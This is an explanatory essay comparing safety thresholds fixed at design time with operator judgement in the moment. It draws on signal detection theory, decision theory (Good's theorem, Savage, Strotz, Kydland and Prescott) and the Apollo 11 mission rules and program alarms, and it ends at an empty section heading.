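# Safety thresholds set in advance versus operator judgement in the moment

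## What a safety threshold is and who can set it

A safety threshold is a limit on a measured quantity, or a defined condition, at which a person or device must take a protective action, such as sounding an alarm, slowing down, stopping or calling for help. Refineries, nuclear reactors, aircraft and hospital wards all have them. Engineers, managers and regulators set most thresholds at design time, the period before a system operates, when they write, review and test its rules. Once the system is running, an operator, such as a pilot, controller, nurse or reviewer, takes charge. Designers in very different fields must decide how much to settle beforehand and how much to leave to the operator's judgement. The question takes much the same form in each field because every threshold involves the same trade-off.

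A distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City had two alarms on its liquid level, one set to sound at a reading of 72 percent and the other, on a separate switch, at about 78 percent. On the day of the 2005 disaster, workers starting up the unit overfilled the tower with flammable liquid. According to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, the liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air. The alarms did not prevent this. An engineer could have set the first alarm at 60 percent, which would have given the crew more warning but also gone off in more start-ups where nothing was wrong. An alarm at 85 percent would have interrupted the crew less often but left them less time to respond.

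A miss is a real danger that no person or automatic system acts to prevent, and a false alarm is a protective action taken when there is no danger. As long as safe and dangerous conditions can produce the same reading, moving the limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### Signal detection theory

The standard account of this trade-off is signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and other electronic signals in the early 1950s and psychologists then took up. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 can come only from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind, so no cut-off can separate all the healthy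 eyes from all the diseased ones.

Signal detection theory represents all the evidence on a single scale, with two curves showing how often each value occurs in safe and in dangerous conditions. The decision-maker acts on any value above a chosen point, called the criterion. Acting in danger is a hit, and failing to act is a miss. Acting in safety is a false alarm, and holding off is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A better instrument moves the curves further apart and can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time, which changing the criterion cannot do.

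A drop in sensitivity is easy to confuse with a stricter criterion. A guard who starts to catch fewer intruders may have become worse at telling intruders from shadows, or may only have begun to want stronger evidence before raising the alarm. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that false alarms distinguish the two cases, because they rise when sensitivity drops and fall when the criterion becomes stricter. The difference matters for tired operators, whose criterion may drift without any new evidence to justify it.

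### Where the best limit lies

Suppose somebody lowers a limit by a hair. The readings in that thin slice now trigger the protective action. Each dangerous one is a miss avoided and each safe one is a new false alarm. Lowering the limit pays as long as the misses avoided are worth more than the false alarms added, so the best limit lies where the two balance. At that point the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the reading is in danger than in safety) equals

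β = [P(safe) / P(danger)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues credit the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. The general formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions, while the formula above gives them a value of zero.

In this example, a plant reading follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 when the plant is safe or 2 when it is in danger, so d′ is 2. Danger is present at 1% of decisions. A miss carries a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm a loss of 5, so β = 99 × 0.005 = 0.495. Because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, it is worth acting on readings that are only half as likely in danger as in safety. For curves of equal width, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set the limit at the midpoint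 between the two means plus ln β / d′. Here that is 1 + ln(0.495)/2, or about 0.65.

At this limit the chance of a false alarm when the plant is safe is 25.8%, and the chance of a miss when it is in danger is 8.8%. The expected cost per decision is therefore 0.99 × 5 × 0.258 + 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.088, which comes to about 2.16. Over 10,000 decisions, 100 of them dangerous, the alternatives look like this:

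| Limit | Misses | False alarms | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4,950 | 2.70 |
| 0.65 | 9 | 2,560 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,570 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 5.11 |

Never acting would produce an average loss of 10 per decision, and always acting would produce 4.95. The loss curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, and a limit of 1 gives a loss only about a tenth higher than the best limit does. The curve gets steep further out, especially on the side of waiting too long. An operator whose limit rises over a long shift moves in that direction.

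Even at the best limit, only about 91 of the roughly 2,650 alarms would be real, or one in 29. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials, faced with similar numbers for cockpit warnings, asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. If it is not, each false alarm does more harm than the interruption alone, because it also makes people less likely to respond to the next real one. The figure of 5 has to include that harm, or the formula will set the limit too low.

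How often the decision recurs also matters. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate means about 29 false alarms daily, according to *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026). The limit of 0.65 would produce more than 700 a day, which no control room could handle. The example makes more sense for a judgement made once a shift, where it would mean a false alarm roughly every fourth shift. Alarms at real plants have far exceeded what people can handle. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators had 275 alarms to recognise and act on in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

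### Three questions inside one

Choosing between a rule and an operator's judgement involves at least three questions: who weighs the costs, who reads the situation, and who or what acts. Douer and Meyer use a similar division, borrowed from earlier research on automation, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

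Swets and colleagues write that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure", and this is true even if nobody writes the costs down. In the plant example, one can work the structure out from the limit. A team that sets the limit at 2 is acting as if a miss were about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The stated costs make it 200 times as bad, and the team may never have noticed the difference. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision-makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to state the ratio of benefits to harms behind their thresholds, or are unaware of it, which makes it unclear whether the thresholds fit the values of the people they affect.

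The weighing can go wrong whether it is done in advance or in the moment. A threshold set in advance can stay in use after the situation has changed, as happened with the HIV blood tests that Swets and colleagues examined. The manufacturers chose the cut-offs, apparently without publishing their reasons. The tests at first screened donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Doctors later used the same cut-offs to diagnose people, although a false positive now meant further tests for somebody who was not infected. The infection rate also ranged from about 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 across the groups who took the tests, and that difference alone would move the best β from about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate to near 1 for the group with the highest.

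The same article has a case in which nobody fixed a limit at all. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks, 121 of them using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. Some technicians almost never reported a crack in a sound specimen, and others nearly always did. Each had in effect a personal threshold. (Their accuracy varied a good deal too, mostly from base to base, so the criterion was not the only trouble.)

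Reading the situation is separate from setting the limit. The reading can come from a pressure gauge or from a person looking at an ultrasound image or a patient's face, and the limit may be equally strict in both cases. Some conditions in rules, such as "the runway is in sight", have traditionally needed a person to judge them.

An alarm by itself does nothing to the plant. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical processes, a worsening fault reaches the alarm thresholds before the protective limits. It first raises an alarm, then trips an interlock (a device that automatically forces or blocks an action), and finally stops the plant. The alarm informs the operator but leaves the response open. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, however, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks that every alarm have a defined response and be set at a level that leaves operators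 enough time to carry it out.

In US nuclear regulation, the decision about when to act is made at design time, whether a machine or a person then carries out the action. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, a plant's licence contains safety limits on important process variables. If a reactor exceeds one, the operating company must shut it down and may not restart it until the regulator agrees. Automatic devices must intervene earlier, at settings that will correct the fault before the reactor reaches the safety limit. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the corresponding settings also go into the licence in advance, but the protective action may be "either automatic or manual".

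With two answers to each question there are eight combinations. The examples here are simplified.

| Weighs the costs | Reads the situation | Acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Instrument | Device | A reactor shuts itself down when pressure passes the licensed setting |
| Designer | Instrument | Operator | A written rule obliges the controller to close a valve when the gauge passes a stated level |
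| Designer | Operator | Device | An inspector rates a crack from 1 to 5, and software blocks the aircraft's release at 3 or above |
| Designer | Operator | Operator | A pilot who cannot see the runway at a prescribed height must climb away |
| Operator | Instrument | Device | A nurse adjusts the pressure at which an infusion pump stops itself |
| Operator | Instrument | Operator | A controller watches a gauge with no marked limit and decides when to cut the feed |
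| Operator | Operator | Device | A machinist hears an odd noise and presses a button that starts an automatic shutdown |
| Operator | Operator | Operator | A nurse thinks a patient looks wrong and fetches a doctor |

The valve rule and the infusion pump are the easiest to misclassify. The controller at the valve is a human in the loop but has no say in the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The pump stops automatically, but it applies a trade-off the nurse chose. Whether a person or a machine performs the last step is therefore a poor guide to whose judgement determined the trade-off.

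Discretion is an operator's permission to choose an action that no rule fixes. An override is a decision, made with or without permission, to act against what the threshold or rule prescribes. Some rules allow a little discretion. The regulation for reprocessing plants, for instance, requires corrective action or a shutdown after a safety limit is exceeded, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety", and presumably somebody has to judge at the time whether it would.

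Overrides are hard to interpret from outside because operators can have different reasons for them. Douer and Meyer model a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and whose operator can always override the classification. The operator has a separate source of information about each object, and so may disagree with the system about whether it is a target. The model also allows operators and designers to value the outcomes differently, in which case they can agree entirely on the evidence and still choose differently. An override based on the operator's own information may add knowledge that the designers lacked, while one based on different values replaces the designers' judgement of the outcomes with the operator's, which is an improvement only if the operator's judgement is better.

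Advocates of setting thresholds at design time argue that people who have time and data, and no emergency to handle, can weigh misses against false alarms more reliably, and can test the threshold and have it reviewed. They think an operator who changes it in the moment, perhaps while tired or under pressure, will usually make it worse.

Supporters of giving operators more discretion argue that the person on duty sees the actual situation, including things that no designer listed and no instrument records. They think a limit set during design will sometimes be plainly wrong in the moment, and that someone on site should be free to depart from it.

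## Why an ideal decision-maker could decide at either time

For one kind of ideal decision-maker, it makes no difference whether a decision is made in advance or in the moment. Supporters of preset thresholds and supporters of operator judgement both assume that the timing matters, so each side's case has to rest on some way in which real people or real rules fall short of that ideal.

The ideal decision-maker maximises expected utility, which means putting a value on every possible outcome and picking the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability. This person knows which observations are possible, keeps the same values throughout and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Such a person loses nothing by writing a contingency plan, which lists in advance what to do after each possible observation.

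Take a pump with a 10% chance of a dangerous fault. Stopping it costs 30 units whether or not it is faulty. Letting it run costs nothing if it is sound and 200 if it is faulty. A vibration sensor gives a rough signal for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones, and a smooth signal for the rest. Over 1,000 such decisions there will be 260 rough signals, 80 of them from faulty pumps, and 740 smooth signals, 20 of them from faulty pumps. The total costs are:

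| Action | After the 260 rough signals | After the 740 smooth signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 7,800 | 22,200 | 30,000 |
| Run | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

A planner at design time compares four whole plans. Always stopping costs 30,000 and always running costs 20,000. Stopping on a rough signal and running on a smooth one costs 7,800 + 4,000 = 11,800, and the reverse costs 38,200. The planner chooses to stop on rough signals and run on smooth ones, at an average cost of 11.8 per decision.

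An operator with no plan waits for the signal. After a rough signal, the chance of a fault is 80 in 260, or about 31%, so running costs 61.5 on average and stopping costs 30. After a smooth signal, the chance is 20 in 740, or 2.7%, so running costs 5.4 on average, which is less than stopping. The operator therefore stops after a rough signal and runs after a smooth one, as the plan prescribes.

The planner and the operator agree because each plan's total is the sum of one entry from each column, and the choice in one column doesn't affect the other. The plan with the lowest total therefore contains the smaller entry from each column. The operator looks at only one column and divides both entries by the number of signals, which doesn't change their order. If there are several decisions in a row, the planner can find the best choice at each of the last ones, then use the values of those choices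 to settle the decision before.

### A fixed action and a fixed policy

Two of the four plans ignore the sensor. The better of these, always running, costs 8.2 more per decision than the best plan overall. Committing to a fixed action wastes the sensor's information, but a fixed policy, such as stopping whenever the signal is rough, can still use it, even if an engineer chose the policy years earlier.

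A safety threshold is a fixed policy, so it ignores only what its conditions leave out, which may be a little or a great deal. People sometimes object that a rule made in advance cannot take account of the situation, and they are right about a fixed action, which stays the same whatever happens.

The gain does not depend on anyone looking at the signal. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the sound advice behind "look before you leap" is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question. In their example, a bettor programs a computer to choose a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the bettor cannot observe and may never learn. An automatic trip on the pump works the same way and gains the full 8.2 with nobody in the room.

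### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can never lower expected utility. His note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954.

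Let f(j, k) be what action j contributes to expected utility through the cases in which observation k comes in. Somebody who acts without looking has to choose one action for all the observations. Somebody who looks first can choose the best action for each. The proof, as Torsell sets it out, comes down to the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

In the pump table, f is each entry divided by 1,000, with a minus sign because the entries are costs. Picking the lower entry in each column cannot cost more than picking one row for both columns. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. Giving each American state the tax system that yields the most income there cannot do worse than using one system for the whole country. The gain is zero if the same action is best whatever the observation. This would be true of the pump if stopping cost 70, because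 the operator would then run it after either signal.

The theorem supports waiting for evidence before acting. It gives no reason to leave the choice to whoever is present when the evidence arrives, because a written policy that responds to the evidence has the same expected utility.

The theorem also has strict conditions. The observation must cost no money, take no time and forfeit no opportunity, which rules out many emergencies, such as the flood of alarms at Milford Haven. Observing must not influence the events the outcome depends on, and the available actions and the values of the outcomes must stay the same. The person must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule afterwards. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that the theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as an engineer who can only put the chance of a fault somewhere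 between 5% and 20%.

Ahmed and Salow identify a further condition. The observation must tell the person exactly which of several non-overlapping possibilities is true. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock with a single hand and 60 possible positions, which a viewer can read only to within one position either way. The viewer can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the position is odd, and the other pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those three are even, so the viewer buys the even bet and loses. The viewer would lose in the same way at every other position, so it is better not to look. The example relies on a disputed view of perception, on which people cannot always tell what their own evidence is. It probably doesn't apply to an operator reading a digital display, but it might apply to one who judges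 a colour or an unmarked dial by eye.

### Savage's small worlds

Choosing a plan in advance is equivalent to choosing step by step only if the decision-maker can also write out the whole plan. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, treats any chain of decisions as a single choice of plan and illustrates this with an omelette. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If the cook considers breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, a complete option must include what to eat if the egg is rotten, as in "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Once the cook has spelled out every option this fully, there is only one decision to make and no reason to wait.

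Savage sums up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing a policy now that covers every detail of one's life. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond any human being, and even a picnic or a game of chess is too complex to plan in full.

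Deciding in advance gets harder as the pump gets more sensors. Ten sensors with two possible signals each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. A planner has to work out the right action for every combination, or find a shortcut that covers them all, while an operator has to work it out only for the combination that occurs. Deciding later therefore saves effort, which is a real advantage, but not for an ideal decision-maker, who can think without effort.

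Savage nevertheless builds his theory on deciding in advance. He argues that people who wait to decide until a problem arises still set out their options and the things that might happen, but they do so in an artificially small world that leaves most things out. He could give no criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Designers therefore have to judge which distinctions will matter. Operators have to judge this too, usually in less time, but they know which situation has come up.

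*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which a decision-maker can always plan for every possibility before acting, and a large world as one in which some possibilities can't be planned for in advance. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians apply Savage's theory everywhere, as if he had never restricted it to small worlds. The same objection applies to the equivalence between deciding in advance and deciding in the moment. The equivalence holds for the pump because that example has only two signals and two actions, but it is much less clear what it implies for a whole refinery.

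### Where the equivalence breaks down

Each condition of the benchmark can fail. For instance, the person who decides in the moment may make more mistakes than the person who wrote the plan. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that even the expectation of such mistakes can make it rational to refuse free information. Suppose Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know, and she may see the first toss before choosing her bet. Whichever side lands first, she should put the chance of the same side landing again at 2/3. At those odds, a small bet that wins or loses $1 gains 33 cents on average, and a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10 loses $2 on average. If she does not look, the best she can expect is to break even. She therefore does better not to look if the chance that she will overreact and make the large bet is more than one in seven.

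A plan would serve Ann better than either course. If she could instruct somebody in advance to make the small bet on whichever side came up first, she would have the full 33 cents and no chance to overreact. A threshold can do the same for an operator. Neth notes that Good's theorem, which covers people deciding what to learn for themselves, fails when one person decides whether another should have more information. Designers make that decision for operators. Finding out how often tired or hurried operators overreact requires evidence that the theory cannot supply.

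People can also depart from a plan without making any mistake, because their values have changed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concludes that somebody who makes the best plan today will generally not want to follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. Suppose an operator counts today's costs and benefits in full and those of any later day at 60%. On Monday the operator considers a repair that will cost 6 units on Friday and save 8 on Saturday. Both days are in the future, so the operator compares a cost of 3.6 with a benefit of 4.8 and plans to do the repair. By Friday the operator has learned nothing new, but the cost now counts in full, so the operator compares 6 with 4.8 and puts the repair off.

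Strotz proves that plans stay consistent only if people discount the future at a constant rate, so that a benefit t days away has the weight kᵗ. At 10% a day, Saturday's 8 units are worth 7.2 of Friday's on whichever day the operator decides, so the operator does the repair. People who discount in any other way can precommit, like Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz thinks people do not precommit more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

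Strotz regards a person over time as many individuals, with no neutral way to say whose preferences should win, so he does not assume that the earlier self is right. But he trusts people to divide their money sensibly between dates that are all some way off, such as over the rest of their lives "starting a couple of years from now". Engineers could be trusted in much the same way when they weigh an interruption against an accident before either is near.

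Designers and operators are usually different people, so their incentives can differ even if nobody's preferences change. An operator may have to answer for every lost hour of production but bear little of the cost of a rare accident. In the pump example, the accident costs 200, but an operator who treats it as costing less than about half that will keep the pump running after a rough signal. The sensor then provides no benefit, even though the operator reads it correctly.

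A third kind of failure counts against the plan, because some observations cannot go into the rule. Either no instrument records them or nobody can describe them precisely enough. Savage explains that a small world neglects distinctions between states of a larger one. Here, the words "smooth signal" cover both pumps that smell of burning and pumps that do not. Suppose the smell comes from half of all faulty pumps and one sound pump in 72, whatever the signal. Among the 740 pumps with a smooth signal, the operator would smell burning at 20, of which 10 would be faulty. Stopping those 20 costs 600, while running them costs 2,000, so acting on the smell saves 1.4 units per decision. (After a rough signal it is best to stop with or without the smell.) A small world can also leave out some states, and then the plan has no response if an unforeseen condition arises.

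### When other people know the rule

People adjust their behaviour to a shutdown limit, unlike a corroding pipe. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* discusses an extreme case based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if the predictor expects the chooser to leave a second, smaller sum alone. A chooser who looks inside first will see that the contents are settled and take both sums. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the chooser is better off refusing a free look.

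Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give a more ordinary case. A government does not want houses on a flood plain, but if people build there anyway, it will prefer paying for flood defences to letting the houses flood. Suppose defences cost the government 5 and flooded houses cost it 8, while a family gains 2 from a protected house and loses 3 on an unprotected one. Once the houses are there, the government builds the defences, because 5 is less than 8. The families know this, so they build, and the government loses 5. If the government could bind itself never to build defences, and the families believed it, they would stay away and the government would lose nothing.

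The government with discretion chooses correctly at every step, and Kydland and Prescott point out that it is not short-sighted either. The loss arises because nothing makes the later government consider how expectations of its policy affected the families' earlier choice. The article mainly applies this to inflation. A government that chooses the best policy afresh each time ends up with more inflation than one bound to stable prices, and no less unemployment. A plant could have the same problem if its control room always accepted overdue maintenance to avoid losing a day's production, because the maintenance department would then have less reason to be on time. The drawback of a binding rule is that if some families build anyway, the government has to let their houses flood and loses 8 instead of 5.

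In other games a known limit helps the opponent. Suppose a customs office can open only half the parcels that arrive, and announces that it will open every parcel above 5 kilograms, which is the heavier half. A smuggler gains 10 from a parcel that gets through and loses 30 on one that customs opens. Knowing the limit, the smuggler sends parcels of 4.9 kilograms and gains 10 every time. If the office instead opens half the parcels at random, the smuggler loses an average of 10 per parcel and does better to send none.

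This is an argument against predictability more than against deciding in advance. The office can write random selection into its rules in advance, and even publish those rules, as long as nobody can predict which parcels it will open. An inspector with full discretion who always opens the scruffiest parcels is as easy to exploit as the weight limit. Kydland and Prescott note that a random strategy can be best in some games, whereas a decision-maker who faces only nature never needs one.

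The choice between thresholds and discretion therefore depends on which of these failures is largest in a given setting, and sometimes the comparison can be calculated. The pump example has no adversary, so suppose that only the operator's mistakes and sense of smell matter. Letting the operator override the sensor gains 1.4 units per decision because the operator can use smell. If the operator also lets the pump run after a randomly chosen share of the rough signals, this loses 8.2 units times that share. The gain and loss are equal when the share is about 17%, so discretion is worth having if the operator wrongly overrides fewer than about one in six rough signals.

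## The case for deciding before operation begins

In the pump example, somebody had already worked out the correct plan. Real designers have to find one, and the main argument for preset thresholds is that people can do this better before a system operates than while it is running. They have more time, can consult more experts, and don't have to make decisions while tired at the end of a night shift. They can write a rule down, test it in simulations, invite criticism, revise it, and agree on who has the authority to act. Operators can also respond faster when they already have an answer. If these claims are true and the rule covers the situation that comes up, the prepared response should usually be better than an improvised one.

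NASA's Apollo programme relied heavily on this reasoning. Before each flight, its staff wrote a book of flight mission rules. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) defines these as agreements among NASA's managers, flight crews, ground controllers and contractors on what to do when something abnormal happens in flight. The rules covered equipment failures, medical problems, trajectory limits and the conditions for abandoning a mission. The crew's safety took priority over everything else.

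### How NASA wrote the Apollo mission rules

Work began about two years before the first launch of a new flight programme, in what NASA called the mission development phase. Staff analysed how failures on board or on the ground could affect the mission and derived constraints from the results. They changed the mission's design to satisfy a constraint if they could. Otherwise they wrote a rule to enforce it, and if no rule would work, they changed the flight profile or the way the crew would use the spacecraft.

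Detailed planning started about six months before launch, when NASA assigned the mission's objectives. Flight controllers each wrote specific rules for their own specialities, using data from earlier flights, ground tests, engineering simulations and design specifications. They and the crew developed the operating procedures at the same time, so that no procedure would require something a rule forbade.

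The testing and training phase began about 90 days before lift-off. Controllers and astronauts used the rules together in simulated missions, which exposed wrong rules and missing ones. Often a rule looked sensible on paper but the team could not carry it out because there was too little time or the necessary data did not arrive. Specialists, contractors and the safety office reviewed the rules, the controllers rewrote them, and the simulations started again. Keyser writes that this cycle continued until lift-off and gave the rules "their finest critique".

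The rules also set go/no-go points, at which the controllers had to decide whether to commit the spacecraft and crew to the next, usually more critical, phase. Charts listed the capabilities that each phase required. If the decision was "no-go", the crew flew an alternative mission or came home.

Unlike a general permission to stop, a go/no-go point requires people to decide whether to proceed. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test of the first Apollo spacecraft. Gene Kranz, who later directed the first Moon landing, recalls in *Oral History 2 Transcript* (Kranz, 1999) that he told the flight controllers afterwards that they had had the opportunity to call off the test and none of them had taken it. He blamed complacency and a lack of toughness, so the fire does not prove that a written stopping rule would have saved the crew, but it does show that people can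 have the authority to stop and still not use it. Keyser was concerned about a different failure, in which nobody knows who may act and the delay can be as disastrous as a wrong action.

According to Keyser, NASA had analysed about 80% of the problems that arose in flight, large and small, and had documented a response before launch. This made choosing the best course of action "essentially automatic" for most failures. Controllers and crews readily solved the other 20% in flight, using the same reasoning they had used to write the rules. Keyser calls solving problems in flight less desirable because they had little or no time to simulate and review the new answer.

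The 80% figure is good evidence that NASA's planners could foresee most of what would go wrong, but weaker evidence that prepared responses were better than improvised ones. Keyser doesn't separate serious failures from trivial ones or compare how well the two groups of responses worked, and the account is NASA's own. The remaining 20% doesn't show how well unaided judgement works either, because Keyser says that developing the rules helped people quickly find answers to problems the rules did not cover.

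### The rule on lost telemetry

While planning Apollo 11, the first Moon landing, NASA worked out which way the lunar module would point at each moment of its descent and ascent. For landing sites more than 20 degrees of longitude from the centre of the Moon's near side, the tracking stations would lose tracking and telemetry (the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground by radio) between 50,000 and 20,000 feet.

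The module's contractors proposed several changes to its hardware, software and procedures, including turning the craft to point its antenna in a better direction. The Apollo Spacecraft Program Office refused to change the hardware or software because of weight, schedule and cost. The astronauts agreed, but they opposed any fixed requirement to turn the craft, at least until simulations showed it was needed. They thought voice contact would be enough for safety. The flight controllers studied what could go wrong without the data and concluded that keeping all communications was mandatory. Their preliminary rules required telemetry and tracking at the start of the descent and throughout it.

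After everyone involved had discussed what various failures would mean without communications, the crew agreed to turn the craft if necessary. Simulations then gave the team a realistic impression of the descent. NASA decided that it did not absolutely need constant telemetry after all, but controllers on the ground still needed adequate data for each go/no-go decision on continuing the descent.

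The controllers' first requirement was too strict, even though they had time, expertise and no emergency. In signal detection terms, they had set the criterion so low that they would have abandoned landings over gaps in the data that turned out to be tolerable. They discovered the mistake through simulation, not further thought. This suggests that being able to test a rule is more useful than having extra time to think about it.

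The version that Keyser reproduces, dated 16 May 1969, gives different responses to the same failure. If all telemetry failed early in the powered descent, the crew had to abort and dock with the command module as soon as possible. Below a point near the surface called low gate, they had to continue the landing, presumably because aborting there would have been more dangerous. If the failure came after landing, they had to take off at the next opportunity.

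NASA still left some of the decision open. Kranz recalls that one of the most controversial questions before launch was how much communication and telemetry was needed to continue. Many people wanted a precise requirement, partly so that they could find the cause if the module crashed. Kranz and Chris Kraft, who ran flight operations, wanted the flight director to decide, and they won. The page in Keyser's report does not specify how long a gap in the data must last to count as a loss, and the flight director may have had discretion over that.

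Kranz needed that discretion almost at once. Communications were poor as the module came round the Moon, and the data disappeared again just as the controllers were due to decide whether to start the powered descent. Kranz waited about 40 seconds, briefly got data back, and then had the controllers decide using the last valid set, which he knew was stale. A no-go would have left only one more chance to land, on the next orbit. The telemetry failed again when the engine started, so the controllers missed a measurement of the propellant and had to rely on the quantities loaded before launch.

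Kranz calls this rule "a pure judgment call" and says it was the only one that really bothered him. The landing succeeded, but one success cannot show that a stricter rule would have been worse. The episode does show that people can decide before operation begins which judgements to leave open and who will make them.

### The Apollo 11 program alarms

Dick Koos, Kranz's simulation supervisor, was responsible for finding weaknesses in the plans. He sat in on planning meetings and noted where people disagreed and where they had settled a question only because they had run out of time. He then built simulations around those points to see whether the team would stand by its decisions.

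In the last month before launch, the controllers spent a couple of weeks either waiting too long and crashing or aborting unnecessarily. They had very little time to respond. At some combinations of altitude and speed, the module would hit the surface whatever the crew did. The data on the controllers' screens was about three seconds old, and they still had to react and pass an instruction to the crew by voice. Kranz concluded that the team had to set its limits in advance, because there would be no time to work them out once trouble started.

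In one of the final simulations, about two weeks before launch by Kranz's account, the module's computer produced a series of program alarms that the team had never studied. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided that they had to abort. Koos told them afterwards that they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the thrusters were still working, and considered an abort only if something besides the alarms was wrong. Kranz was furious with Koos but told Bales to write a set of rules for program alarms, however long it took. Bales phoned late that night to say that Koos had been right. The next day, according to Hersch in *Troubleshooting 101*, the team trained for four more hours on program alarms.

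Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales from a back room, kept a pencilled list of alarms under the plexiglass on his console. In *Computer Overload and The Apollo 11 Lunar Landing*, Garman describes the list as the official result of a quick study of all the alarms after the aborted simulation.

During the real descent the computer raised five alarms of this kind, the first 316 seconds after the powered descent began and the last at 594 seconds, according to MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969). They meant that the computer did not have time for all its jobs and was dropping the least important ones. In the transcript in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, where some times are off by several seconds, 27 seconds pass between Neil Armstrong's first report of an alarm and Houston's reply that the landing could go on. In the meantime, Bales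 and his support team had checked guidance, navigation and control and found nothing wrong. Kranz says they had missed this check in training.

Engineers at the MIT laboratory that had written the software were listening too. Martin, who was deputy director of a group there, recalls in *Apollo 11* (1994) that they knew the computer was overloaded but could not work out in real time how dangerous this was or what had caused it. Martin had never seen or heard of such an alarm during preflight testing. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about speed, because the MIT engineers knew the software extremely well and lacked only a prepared answer. The comparison is imperfect because they were following events from Massachusetts and the decision was not theirs. Martin remembers Garman's advice to continue as a "gutsy call" made in a split second, but the list on the console suggests that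 Garman had done most of the thinking beforehand.

The preparation also had gaps. Buzz Aldrin, who was monitoring the module's computer during the landing, later told NASA that nobody had told him about the work on alarms and that he was "very much in the dark" when one appeared. The crew's training could not have exposed the fault behind the alarms either. Following their written procedures, the astronauts had set a radar switch in a way that kept the computer checking for unnecessary data. This took up about 13% of the computer's working time, according to Eyles (2004) in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. Martin later found out that the switch used in training was not connected to a real computer.

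The rule worked even though its writers didn't know about the fault, because it depended on which functions were still working, not on what had caused the alarm. Two earlier design decisions helped in the same way. The programmers had designed the computer to keep running its most important jobs when overloaded, and reviewers had insisted on at least 10% spare memory for unforeseen contingencies, according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. Designers can therefore prepare for some failures that they can't describe in advance.

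NASA was also lucky. Koos's alarm exercise was the last or second-to-last run in the planned training, and the controllers, who were unprepared for the alarms, aborted the simulated landing. Without that exercise, they would have first faced the alarms during the real landing and might have aborted it too.

Simulations may not predict what people will do in flight. At a press conference after the mission, Armstrong explained that the crew were usually "spring-loaded to the abort position" in simulations but spring-loaded to land in the real flight. The same alarm could therefore lead to a different decision because the crew wanted something different. This is a reason to fix the response in advance, but it also means that a rule may seem to work in a simulator partly because nobody there has much to lose by obeying it.

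Apollo 11 also shows how a written rule can pass on what one crew learned. The module landed about four miles past its target. Kranz, quoted by NASA, thought the main reason was air left in the tunnel between the two spacecraft, which gave the module a small push as they separated. On all later missions, controllers had to check the tunnel pressure and give a "go" before the crew could undock.

### Pressure on the designers

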